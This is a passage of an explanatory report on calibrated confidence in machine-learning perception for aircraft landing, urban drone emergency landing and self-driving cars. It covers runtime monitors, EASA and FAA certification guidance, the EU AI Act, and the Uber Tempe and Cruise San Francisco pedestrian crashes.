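| 3 minutes | Open field | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 170 |
| Under 1 minute | Nothing within safe reach | – | 1 in 5 | Any value |

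Now suppose that fences and staff keep the pad clear on all but one in 10,000 approaches. If the detector finds 87% of people, as it did within its ODD, a "no person" answer reduces the probability to about one in 77,000. The aircraft can land straight away. With the recall of 0.51 from all flights, the probability is only about one in 20,000. The aircraft should then divert if it has 12 minutes left but land if it has seven, although the camera has given the same answer both times. (The fence contributes far more than the detector in this example. If someone were on the pad in one approach in 100, even the better detector would leave a probability of about one in 760.)

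This also weakens the case for underconfidence. Early in the flight, too much doubt causes a short detour. With three minutes left, if the true probability is one in 77,000 but the system calculates one in 100, the aircraft leaves a good pad for the open field, where the risk is about 460 times as high.

No single confidence threshold suits every row of the table. The system would need a probability that is accurate over a wide range, and would have to weigh it against the energy left and the sites within reach. DLR's safety switch outputs only "trustworthy" or "not trustworthy", which is enough to warn a pilot but not enough for an autopilot to choose between a doubtful pad and an open field.

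### Drones that choose their own landing site

A drone in trouble over a city may have no landing pad to go to and has to find a site itself. In *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV*, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet (2021) studied a 7-kilogram drone that delivers defibrillators. They rated the severity of possible accidents from 1 to 5. Hitting a person on the ground is rated 4, for a single death, and causing a road accident is rated 5, because several people could die. A parachute reduces the first rating to 2 but not the second, since even a slow drone can cause a crash on a busy road. Their system therefore looks for sites away from roads and then opens a parachute. The same approach to people on the ground would not work for an air taxi, which is far too heavy.

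The main network labels every pixel of the camera picture as road, tree, building and so on, and the system proposes sites that appear free of hazards. A monitor then examines each proposed site using Monte Carlo dropout. It runs the network ten times with different random parts switched off, and calculates the mean and standard deviation of the "road" score for each pixel. The pixel passes only if

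mean + 3 × standard deviation ≤ 0.125.

The limit is 0.125, the chance of picking road in a blind guess among the network's eight categories. For example, a pixel with a mean road score of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.02 passes, because the mean plus three standard deviations is 0.11. If the standard deviation is 0.04, the total is 0.17 and the monitor rejects the pixel, even though the main network classified it as something other than road.

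Guerin and colleagues first tried this on two pictures. On one, taken at sunset, the main network clearly failed, and the monitor flagged much of the road that the network had missed. But the researchers acknowledge that the monitor still missed many areas containing roads. These are confident errors of the kind they rate most dangerous. Dropout, like an ensemble, cannot detect a mistake that every run repeats.

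The following year, Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet measured the effect on 70 pictures taken about 50 metres above various cities, in *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (2022). They counted a site as unsafe if it contained any road, car or building. All the monitors start by running the network again on a full-resolution crop of the site, because the first pass uses a shrunken picture to save time. Some add dropout, and some add a category check, which rejects a site if the network gives substantial scores to both a safe and an unsafe label.

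| Monitor | Unsafe sites caught | Safe sites refused | Caught in fog | Refused in fog | Extra time per normal picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-resolution crop | 81.6% | 10.5% | 65.7% | 20.0% | 2 s |
| Crop and dropout | 81.6% | 10.7% | 65.7% | 20.3% | 35 s |
| Crop and category check | 89.6% | 18.7% | 78.3% | 30.2% | 2 s |
| All three | 91.2% | 20.9% | 81.3% | 33.4% | 36 s |

Dropout alone caught no larger share of the unsafe sites than the sharper crop did, and it took half a minute longer, which a failing drone may not have. In artificial fog, a third of the unsafe sites passed the check. Guerin and colleagues point out that their network has only two dropout layers, whereas the theory behind the method assumes one after every layer, so other networks might do better. Still, most of the benefit came from the extra image detail, and very little from measuring the network's uncertainty.

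The study also shows that needless refusals can leave the drone with a more hazardous landing site. If the monitor rejects the best-ranked site, the system tries the next one, and if it rejects them all, the drone opens its parachute where it is. Guerin and colleagues therefore scored the hazard of the site where the drone ended up. When they simulated a camera fault that shifts pixels, the category check raised the share of unsafe sites caught from 69.5% to 80.8%. But the monitor's contribution to reducing the hazard score fell from 0.134 to 0.053, on a scale where 1 is an unsafe site, because the stricter monitor rejected too many good sites. It also did somewhat worse overall in most of the other conditions, although it helped when they altered the brightness.

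All of these monitors judge a site once, from a distance. The system in *Vision-Based Risk Aware Emergency Landing for UAVs in Complex Urban Environments* (de la Torre-Vanegas, Soriano-García and colleagues, 2025) keeps checking during the descent. It maps the risk of everything the camera sees and stores the highest value at each spot, so a patch of road stays marked as dangerous after a car has left it. Below 30 metres it widens the margin around hazards by an amount that depends on height. It also pauses the descent whenever the chosen site moves too far from the point below the drone. Storing the highest value helps if the network detects a person in one frame and misses them in the next, but it also preserves every false alarm, so the acceptable landing area can only shrink as the drone looks at the same ground.

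The researchers tested it in four urban scenes, with 100 trials per configuration, by moving a simulated drone through real aerial video. Between 90% and 100% of the landings succeeded, compared with 45% to 86% at random sites. A landing counted as a success if there was nothing high-risk within half a metre. The videos had no correct labels, so the researchers judged this with the network's own risk map, as seen from a virtual camera at 30 metres. If the network mistook a person for grass from that height, the test would have counted that spot as safe to land on.

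## What aviation regulators ask of a model's confidence

Daedalean, Airbus and DLR each chose their own tests of how far to trust a network's answers. A company must also satisfy a regulator before putting such a system into service. In Europe, the latest finished guidance is Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024. It uses Daedalean's landing aid as an example.

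EASA calls Issue 02 a first set of usable objectives. It is not law, and EASA does not promise approval to anyone who follows it. But EASA can apply it to a particular project through a certification review item, which sets out how an applicant will deal with something the existing rules do not cover. EASA has already done this with several manufacturers, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. The three work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, companies that would need such approvals.

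### Who decides to land

EASA sorts systems by how much of a decision they take over from people:

| Level | What the system does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Adds to what the crew can perceive | Combining or predicting flight information |
| 1B | Helps the crew choose | Suggesting a radio frequency |
| 2A | Decides and acts, with the pilot monitoring everything | Landing or going around at decision height |
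| 2B | Shares authority with the pilot and can reassign tasks | A virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person stepping in only after an alert | A drone in a fleet with one supervisor |
| 3B | Decides and acts with nobody supervising | – |

Decision height is the height at which a crew must go around unless they can see the runway. In the Level 2A example, the system decides whether to land or go around and carries out that decision. The pilot can still override it, for instance by going around after the system has decided to land.

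The pilot has little time to intervene. At 140 knots on a normal 3° descent, an aircraft at 200 feet is about 16 seconds from the ground. In clear weather the pilot can check the system by looking out of the window, but in thick fog the pilot has only the instruments and may see no reason to intervene if the system is confidently wrong.

Under EASA's scheme, the applicant classifies a system once, according to the most it can do, so its level is the same in both kinds of weather. The level does not reflect how much harm an error could cause, which a separate safety assessment covers.

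### From uncertainty to a failure probability

Safety analysts normally assign failure probabilities to hardware but not to software. Software does not wear out, so developers rely on a disciplined process to prevent mistakes and design the wider system to limit the damage from any that remain. For machine learning, EASA instead wants developers to use a model's measured performance to estimate the probability of each relevant kind of failure. It also wants the resulting risk to be no higher than that of an equivalent conventional system.

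The main steps are:

1. List the sources of uncertainty and classify each as aleatory or epistemic.
2. Reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical. Where the assessment uses numbers, account for the rest in a way that does not compromise safety.
3. Deal with epistemic uncertainty through learning assurance, EASA's name for controls on the data, training and testing.
4. List the ways the model can fail and the means of detecting each one.
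5. Turn the performance metrics into a conservative estimate of how often each failure will occur.
6. Add a margin for the generalisation gap.
7. Find the conditions in which errors are unusually large, and restrict the system's use or change its design to deal with them.

Under EASA's definitions, sensor noise and badly drawn labels are aleatory sources of uncertainty for a runway detector, while a type of runway missing from the training images is an epistemic source.

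Learning assurance happens mostly before the aircraft flies, and some epistemic uncertainty will remain. Daedalean's network, for example, was badly overconfident on new runways. EASA notes that a model may be able to estimate its own uncertainty and that monitors may use the estimate. But the steps above do not require the estimate to account for whatever the training failed to cover, and they set no test of its accuracy.

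EASA leaves the list of failures to the developer, but confident errors need a separate entry. Suppose a network checks whether a runway is clear. If the developer lists only "misses an obstacle", the resulting probability combines low-confidence misses, which lead to a go-around, with confident misses, which lead to a landing.

They also need a lot of evidence. Suppose the network makes one decision per landing and each flight lasts an hour, so that the FAA's hourly limits can serve as limits per landing. If a test of n independent landings produces no confident error, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n:

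| Worst effect of the error | Permitted probability | Error-free landings needed |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion |

General-purpose bounds on the generalisation gap need even more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard one, gives a margin of √(ln 20 / 2n) at the same level of confidence. For 300,000 landings this is 0.0022, more than 200 times the limit for a major failure, and it doesn't shrink even if the test produces no errors. EASA expects some margins to be too large to use. It suggests constraining the training further to get a tighter bound, or changing the system around the model.

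Other bounds are based on the complexity of the network, and these can be misleading. In *MLEAP*, a research project for EASA, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who used one to choose between two networks could pick the one that does worse on new data.

Learning assurance depends on a dataset being complete and representative. In the same project, Galibert and colleagues tested a range of methods and tools for checking these properties in tables and images. They found many of them useful, but none measured either property directly, and all needed careful interpretation by experts. A developer can therefore follow the process for epistemic uncertainty without getting a figure for how much uncertainty remains.

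EASA also points out that these errors are averages. If 1% of landings are in haze and all the confident errors happen there, an average rate of one in 100,000 means one in 1,000 in haze. The instruction to look for conditions with large errors should help, provided the developer has enough hazy images and thinks to group them.

In a footnote, EASA acknowledges that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis "is challenging" and needs further investigation. Part of the difficulty is that a softmax score applies to one image, a test result to a collection of images, and a safety limit to an hour of flight. Converting one to another requires assumptions about how landing approaches differ and how long errors last. The estimate for Daedalean's tracker, for example, depended heavily on how long misses last.

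Duplicating the network has the same difficulty. EASA tells developers who rely on redundancy to check that supposedly independent parts have uncorrelated errors. If two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if the second network misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first one misses, both will miss one obstacle in 10,000.

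The assessment continues once the system is in service. Developers have to decide in advance what data to record, which measurements would show that a design assumption no longer holds, and what values should trigger action. EASA mentions distribution shift and near misses as things to look for. Such monitoring might have helped with the Boeing altimeters, where recorded flight data revealed far more faults than the airlines' reports did. For a classifier, someone would also have to establish what was really on the runway, because a recording that contains only a picture, the answer "clear" and a confidence of 0.999 doesn't show whether the answer was right.

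### Monitors and what the crew learns from them

EASA expects a system to detect inputs from outside the conditions it was built for. The agency distinguishes the operational domain of the whole system from the operational design domain (ODD) of the machine-learning part. DLR's test aircraft, for example, could fly higher and faster than the limits set for its person detector.

If an input falls outside the ODD, another function has to take over from the model and keep the output safe. Outside the operational domain, the system can't work at all, so the crew needs an alert and a procedure. EASA considers these boundaries fairly simple to monitor when the input is a short list of sensor readings but much harder for images, where it suggests out-of-distribution detection. The experiments with runway and landing-site monitors support this assessment.

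Issue 02 also covers output-confidence monitoring, which compares the model's confidence with a specified level. Under objectives EXP-18 and EXP-19, the crew's training and instructions should include procedures for responding to both kinds of monitor, and the crew should receive information about unsafe operating conditions in time to act.

These requirements are sensible, and the crew of Turkish Airlines flight 1951 had no similar safeguards for their altimeter fault. But they help only when a monitor reacts. Suppose a landing system accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.999, and its designers therefore expect no more than one error in 1,000 accepted answers. If answers at that level are right only 99% of the time, ten in 1,000 will be wrong. The confidence monitor will accept all ten, and the crew will have no reason to start the procedure they were trained in.

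A confidence monitor therefore works only as well as the model is calibrated. The developer could use the data already gathered for the safety assessment to count how many accepted answers were wrong, and raise the threshold or recalibrate the model if there were too many. EASA's performance metrics could include this count, but the safety-assessment steps do not specifically mention it.

### The two highest assurance levels

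Aviation developers give each part of a system an assurance level, which determines how rigorously it must be developed. Level A is for parts whose failure could be catastrophic, B for hazardous failures, C for major ones and D for minor ones. EASA says in Issue 02 of its guidance that it will initially refuse machine-learning components that contain anything at level A or B, because there is little operational experience with the guidance and no agreed way yet to meet some of the hardest objectives at those levels. It will reconsider once it has more experience.

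For landing systems, the limit allows the following:

- A display that helps a pilot who can see the runway is acceptable. Balduzzi and colleagues rated wrong guidance from Daedalean's system as major in this use, which corresponds to level C.
- Using the same network to steer an aircraft that lands itself is not, because wrong guidance would be catastrophic and the network would need level A.
- A classifier that decides by itself whether an air taxi's pad is empty would probably not be acceptable either. By the FAA's classes for large aeroplanes, killing one person on the ground would be hazardous, which means level B.

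The Level 2A system in EASA's decision-height example could be acceptable or unacceptable, depending on visibility. If the pilot can see the runway, a developer might argue that a wrong decision to land is only a major failure, because the pilot would notice and go around. In fog too thick for the pilot to check, the same decision could destroy the aircraft. The system would then be unacceptable in the weather where a crew would find it most useful.

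A developer cannot avoid the limit by splitting a function between several networks. With conventional equipment, developers can sometimes lower the assurance level of one part because an independent part backs it up, but EASA does not allow such reductions inside a machine-learning component. It does allow different components to have different levels, so a design could have conventional equipment fly the approach and a network only add warnings. Even then, a crew used to the warnings might take the absence of one as evidence that the runway is clear.

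The systems expected to be approved first are more modest. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, expected the first applications to be alerts that an aircraft may overrun the runway, followed by the detection of other traffic. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025.

### The AI Act and EASA's newer proposals

The EU AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, came into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements for high-risk systems are in Chapter III, Section 2. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. Article 13 requires instructions that state how accurate the system is and which circumstances could change that. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people overseeing the system must be made aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answers.

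None of these articles requires calibrated confidence. A manufacturer could truthfully declare that a runway classifier is 99.5% accurate even if it gives nearly all its wrong answers with a confidence of 0.999. A pilot could use the declared figure to judge how often to expect an error, but not to recognise one. Information about the conditions that reduce accuracy would be more useful, because a pilot can see some of them, such as haze.

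These requirements reach aircraft indirectly, through aviation rules. Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the requirements into account. The Act originally applied them to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay until August 2028 at the latest. A manufacturer of landing systems has more reason to watch EASA's timetable than these dates.

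EASA published the first of its proposed rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that respond to Section 2 of the Act, and expects them to maintain the current level of safety. The consultation ran for three months, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, so it includes systems that land or go around under a pilot's supervision but not ones that do so alone.

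A second proposal, planned for 2026 according to Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), is supposed to fit this general framework into the rules for each part of aviation. The first text therefore contains high-level requirements that don't depend on any particular technology, as the training company CAE explained in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. It mainly covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics, all of which Issue 02 already covered. The biggest change is in legal standing, because Issue 02 was only guidance and the new specifications are meant to become part of the regulatory framework.

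Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper followed on 3 June 2026, with comments due by 12 August. Unlike Issue 02, it covers Level 3, where the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicitly stated knowledge (EASA, 2026).

The most detailed description of its approach to uncertainty is in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned blog post about the opening chapters. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can exhaustively verify a learning system and aims instead to bound and manage the uncertainty. This relies heavily on the ODD. Since engineers can't trace each answer back to a written requirement, they show that the model gave it under conditions for which they have tested the model. Issue 02 used the ODD in a similar way, so this looks more like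 a clearer statement of the earlier approach than a new one.

Delegated oversight is one of two changes that mefby reports that could make more difference to landing systems. Under it, an independent system does the monitoring that a pilot would do at Level 2. Its value would depend on what it could observe. If it used the same camera and similar training images, it might well accept the same false runway, whereas a pilot looking out of the window might not.

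The other is a credit for "net safety benefit". EASA could lower the required assurance level by one for a system that makes flying safer overall, but not where the system's failure would be catastrophic, and never below a set minimum. An EASA board would judge each case. Issue 02 allowed no reductions within machine-learning components. If EASA still refuses levels A and B, the credit might lower some level-B functions, perhaps including the check of an air taxi's pad, to level C, which would be acceptable.

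To claim the credit, an applicant would need to know how often the system is wrong, which the model's own confidence doesn't establish. The proposal also provides for shadow operations, in which a system runs during real flights without controlling anything, and these could be used to measure the error rate. A fleet that makes 1,000 landings a day would need 300 days to collect the 300,000 landings in the earlier example, which is feasible for a major failure. Collecting enough landings for a hazardous failure would take about 82 years.

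Neither proposal was binding in late 2026. EASA (2026) listed both as proposals in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, and the agency's consultation page was still titled "Proposed Issue 3" in December. Issue 02 therefore remained the finished guidance for individual projects.

### The FAA and the joint standard

The FAA prefers to start with real applications and settle new questions in an issue paper for each project, whereas EASA wrote general guidance before approving anything. The FAA's roadmap for AI safety assurance, published in 2024, contains principles but no detailed certification rules. One is to start with functions that can do little harm. Another is to distinguish "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. The roadmap limits the first approvals to learned systems.

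Bezzecchi and colleagues describe an early case from Collins Aerospace, a function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. A small neural network replaces an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D, and gave the FAA details of the network, its operational design domain (ODD), its training data and its test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on how to show compliance and recorded the method in an approved issue paper.

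The case shows that a neural network can get through the existing process, but it is probably little evidence that a network using camera images could. The original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so Collins could test the network on as many inputs as it liked, but nobody has a program that supplies the right answer for every possible picture of a runway.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has listed six properties for which applicants will have to set requirements and provide evidence:

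- precision, meaning how closely the output agrees with the expected output in the data
- behaviour inside and outside the ODD
- expected error when the model makes predictions
- level of confidence, a statistical assessment of how good the output is
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data

This comes closer to calibration than EASA's safety-assessment steps do, because an applicant has to produce both an error figure and a confidence figure for the deployed system. But the list does not include comparing the two to check that answers with 99.9% confidence are wrong no more than one time in 1,000. An applicant could therefore measure them separately and never find out that the model is overconfident.

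The United States still has no settled way to certify more critical systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, describes uncertainty about how to use and certify machine learning with confidence in functions such as flight control and collision avoidance.

The two regulators usually keep their requirements compatible by accepting the same industry standards. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been developing one for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. The draft covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. For aircraft, it goes no higher than level C, in line with EASA's refusal to accept levels A and B. For air traffic control systems, which have their own scales, it goes one level higher than Issue 02.

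The drafting committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), treat a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They equate safety in machine learning with performance at set thresholds and an accepted amount of error. On this view, a wrong answer need not count as a defect if the model as a whole stays within its error allowance. If the allowance counts all errors together, a model could meet it even if its few mistakes were all confident enough to pass the confidence check.

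The committee left human factors out of the first issue of the standard, so it won't specify what a pilot should see when a model's confidence is low. EUROCAE is preparing a separate report on that subject.

The first SAE ballot on the standard closed in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked use cases are due in mid-2027.

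Calibration does not appear by name in Issue 02's safety-assessment steps, the FAA's six properties, the AI Act's articles on accuracy and transparency, or the committee's slides. (The safety chapter of Issue 02 does use the word "calibrated", in a note about maintenance equipment.) EASA's descriptions of NPA 2025-07 and Proposed Issue 03 don't mention calibration either, but they are too brief to rule out a requirement in the detailed text. A regulator could still ask for calibration evidence under several existing headings, such as performance metrics, output-confidence monitoring or the FAA's level of confidence.

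### Objections from industry, regulators and pilots

Manufacturers' main complaint is that they would have to certify the same system twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues argue that unless EASA and the FAA agree on a common process, the cost of two certifications would probably keep machine learning, and any safety benefits it offers, out of aircraft altogether. They want the regulators to adopt the joint standard quickly, run pilot projects together and accept each other's findings under the existing US-EU safety agreement. The regulators have pledged to make full use of that agreement for new technologies. EASA has also said that the amount of evidence should be proportionate to the risk and to how much people rely on the system.

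EASA's main worry about the standard was that it would arrive too late to support the new European rules, and repeated delays have justified that worry. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to testing the finished product. Daedalean's experience supports the FAA. The company had helped design the development process that EASA recommends, but measurements on runways not used in development exposed its network's overconfidence. The standard's defenders can fairly reply that a good process leads developers to set such runways aside.

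One could also object that the level-C limit holds back systems that might prevent accidents. The committee answers that the limit, like the exclusion of models that keep learning in service, guards against unknown risks in a new technology. EASA's proposed credit for net safety benefit partly addresses the objection.

EASA's example of Level 2B is a virtual co-pilot for a reduced crew. Pilots' unions have long campaigned against flying airliners with fewer than two pilots. As a safeguard, EASA requires that the human be able to intervene in every decision at Level 2. In its September 2026 paper, it added that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since people can trust a system's outputs too much or too little. It asks authorities to check that the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal situations. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows that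 the agency has moved overreliance from its ethics assessment to human factors, where designers must address it through displays, alerts and training.

To have a realistic role in the decision to land, the pilot needs a way to judge the runway that does not depend on the network, and enough time to use it. With two pilots in clear weather, one can look outside while the other watches the instruments. A single pilot in fog, 16 seconds from the ground, may have little to rely on besides the system's stated confidence.

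## Two self-driving car crashes that followed misclassification

A self-driving car can have even less time than that pilot. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian 5.6 seconds after first detecting her. In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, misidentified the point of impact, and dragged her while pulling over. Investigators published detailed records of how the software classified events in both crashes and what each car did next.

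### Tempe, second by second

Just before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo XC90 was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, well away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the next few seconds from the car's data.

Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", which meant unknown. It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its label. For example, it normally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would drive along that lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

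The labels and paths below come from the NTSB's record. The last column is calculated from the NTSB's speeds and distances and ignores the time brakes take to build up force.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Steady braking needed to stop in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | 2.5 m/s² |
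| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between standing still and along the next lane | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | 4.0 m/s² |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | 8.4 m/s² |

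A driver slowing for a traffic light typically brakes at 2 or 3 m/s², so for about two seconds an ordinary stop would have avoided hitting her. The car did not slow down for her in that time. It planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later there was no longer time to do so.

Software can calculate an object's speed and direction by comparing its positions over time. At an assumed walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, the woman came 75 centimetres closer to the car's lane every half second. Software that kept her earlier positions could have predicted that she would enter the lane. Each time Uber's software gave her a new label, it had only one position to work with, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was.

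Losing the history was only part of the problem. The label stayed at "bicycle" from 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, and the software still predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a cyclist there normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, though a steady "pedestrian" label might have worked better. The software did not assign pedestrians a goal of crossing outside a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept recognising them as pedestrians.

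### Why the changing labels did not count as doubt

The label changed at least seven times in 4.4 seconds. Like disagreement within an ensemble, this was evidence of epistemic uncertainty. But Uber's path prediction used the current label and did not account for how recently it had changed. Resetting the history also removed the evidence that all these "new" objects were one person walking steadily across the road.

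The NTSB's timeline doesn't include confidence scores, so it doesn't show whether the labels were confident errors in the strict sense. They had the same effect as confident errors, because the software based its prediction entirely on the current label.

The label "other" meant that the software had not identified the object. The software treated such objects as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. An unidentified object could be a person, so the software should have allowed for a wider range of possible movements.

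Suppose the software had instead kept a probability for each label, with only 10% on "pedestrian", and had assumed that half of pedestrians in that position keep walking. It would then have estimated at least a 5% chance of someone entering the lane, which is ample reason to slow down.

Uber had reason to expect people to cross the road away from crosswalks. Its test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they occasionally encountered people doing this. The NTSB accepted that a system under development will misclassify objects, but concluded that Uber had not adequately managed the risk.

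### The one-second delay

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber called this delay "action suppression". It applied when avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. During the delay, the software checked whether the hazard was real and searched for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB it was worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres.

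The operator got no alert when the delay began. She had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

When the delay ended, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. In that situation, the system was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, but not to brake hard just to reduce the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

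Without the delay, the car would have begun braking 1.2 seconds before impact but would still have hit her at more than 30 mph, because at 5 m/s³ the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With that limit and no delay, the car would have hit her at a little over 20 mph. Both speeds are rough estimates from the recorded data. There was a much larger opportunity to slow the car in the preceding four seconds, while the labels were changing.

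The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber's design switched off whenever the car drove itself. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes weren't able to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. In those 17, the car didn't need to stop completely, because slowing down gave her time to get across.

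After the crash, Uber turned Volvo's braking back on, removed the delay, and made the software keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. It also made the software account for people crossing away from crosswalks. When Uber replayed the sensor data through the newer software, it recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. Because many things had changed at once, the result doesn't show how much keeping the earlier positions contributed.

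### San Francisco: the wrong type of impact

In January 2024, Cruise released a partly redacted technical review of its crash, written by the engineering consultancy Exponent (Cruise, 2024). On the evening of 2 October 2023, a pedestrian entered a crosswalk against the signal, walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the next one. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there. The impact threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

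Cruise's software had tracked her correctly up to the first collision. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a crash between them, but the planning software checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The software sent its first braking command about half a second after she landed, in response to an unidentified obstruction, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph.

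Sources disagree on whether the car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that a braking command at the moment she landed would just have prevented contact, but it judged that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, puts more weight on the missed warnings. It points out that the car sped up the whole time she was crossing its lane, and that a crash a few feet away should have signalled danger. Braking the instant she landed would have left no time to recognize her, so the argument that the car could have avoided her depends mainly on the two seconds before that.

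The next error is less disputed. After the impact, the software had to work out what kind of collision had occurred:

1. The car detected an impact and looked up the objects it had been tracking just beforehand to determine where on the car it had occurred.
2. The pedestrian was so close that the lidar, a laser sensor, could barely see her. Only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view.
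3. The resulting track put her beside the car instead of in front of it.
4. The software concluded that this was a side impact, which it treated as less severe than a frontal one.
5. For a side impact, the prescribed response was to pull over in the outermost lane. For a frontal one, it would have been an emergency stop.

The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove on, dragging the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the lane edge wrong, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

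Pulling over after another vehicle has scraped the side of a car gets the car out of traffic and reduces the risk of a second crash. But it causes the worst of the harm when a person is underneath the car. The software carried out the response as designed, but that response was meant for a different event.

The pedestrian's unstable label did not cause this. When choosing how to respond to a collision, Cruise's software treated any object that was not a motor vehicle or similarly large as a vulnerable road user, even if it had not identified the object. This was much safer than Uber's treatment of unknown objects. But the software had to classify the location of the impact as front, rear, left or right. Like the zip-code reader shown a squashed bug, it had no "none of these" option, so it produced a definite classification even with a poor view of the person. An "uncertain" category that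 triggered the emergency stop would have covered this case.

That caution would have done little harm, because the car had already stopped. If driving off with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should move only when the chance of someone being underneath is less than one in 10,000. No reasonable estimate could have been that low after the car had detected a pedestrian being hit nearby, lost track of her, and then struck something it treated as a possible person.

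According to Koopman's timeline, remote staff were connected to the car's video and sound within five seconds of the impact, but by then the car was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian on the bonnet. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) concludes that the car could have avoided the dragging entirely by waiting for their confirmation before moving.

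A check that did not involve recognising people finally stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was holding back the car, and one rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others. The software detected this 5.8 seconds after the impact, treated it as a fault and brought the car to a halt three seconds later. Without this check, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

### The price of caution on the road

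An unnecessary go-around, in which an aircraft breaks off its landing, adds several minutes to the flight for another approach. When a self-driving car's classification is uncertain, the car can often ease off the accelerator, which adds a second or two to the trip. The strength of the car's response can also vary, whereas a go-around is all or nothing.

Hard braking is more likely than gentle braking to cause a rear-end collision. Suppose a car is travelling at 45 mph, and the driver one second behind it needs 1.5 seconds to react. If the front car brakes at 7 m/s² and the second car can brake no harder than that, the second car hits the first. If the front car slows at 2 m/s² and the second driver brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 5 metres before their speeds match.

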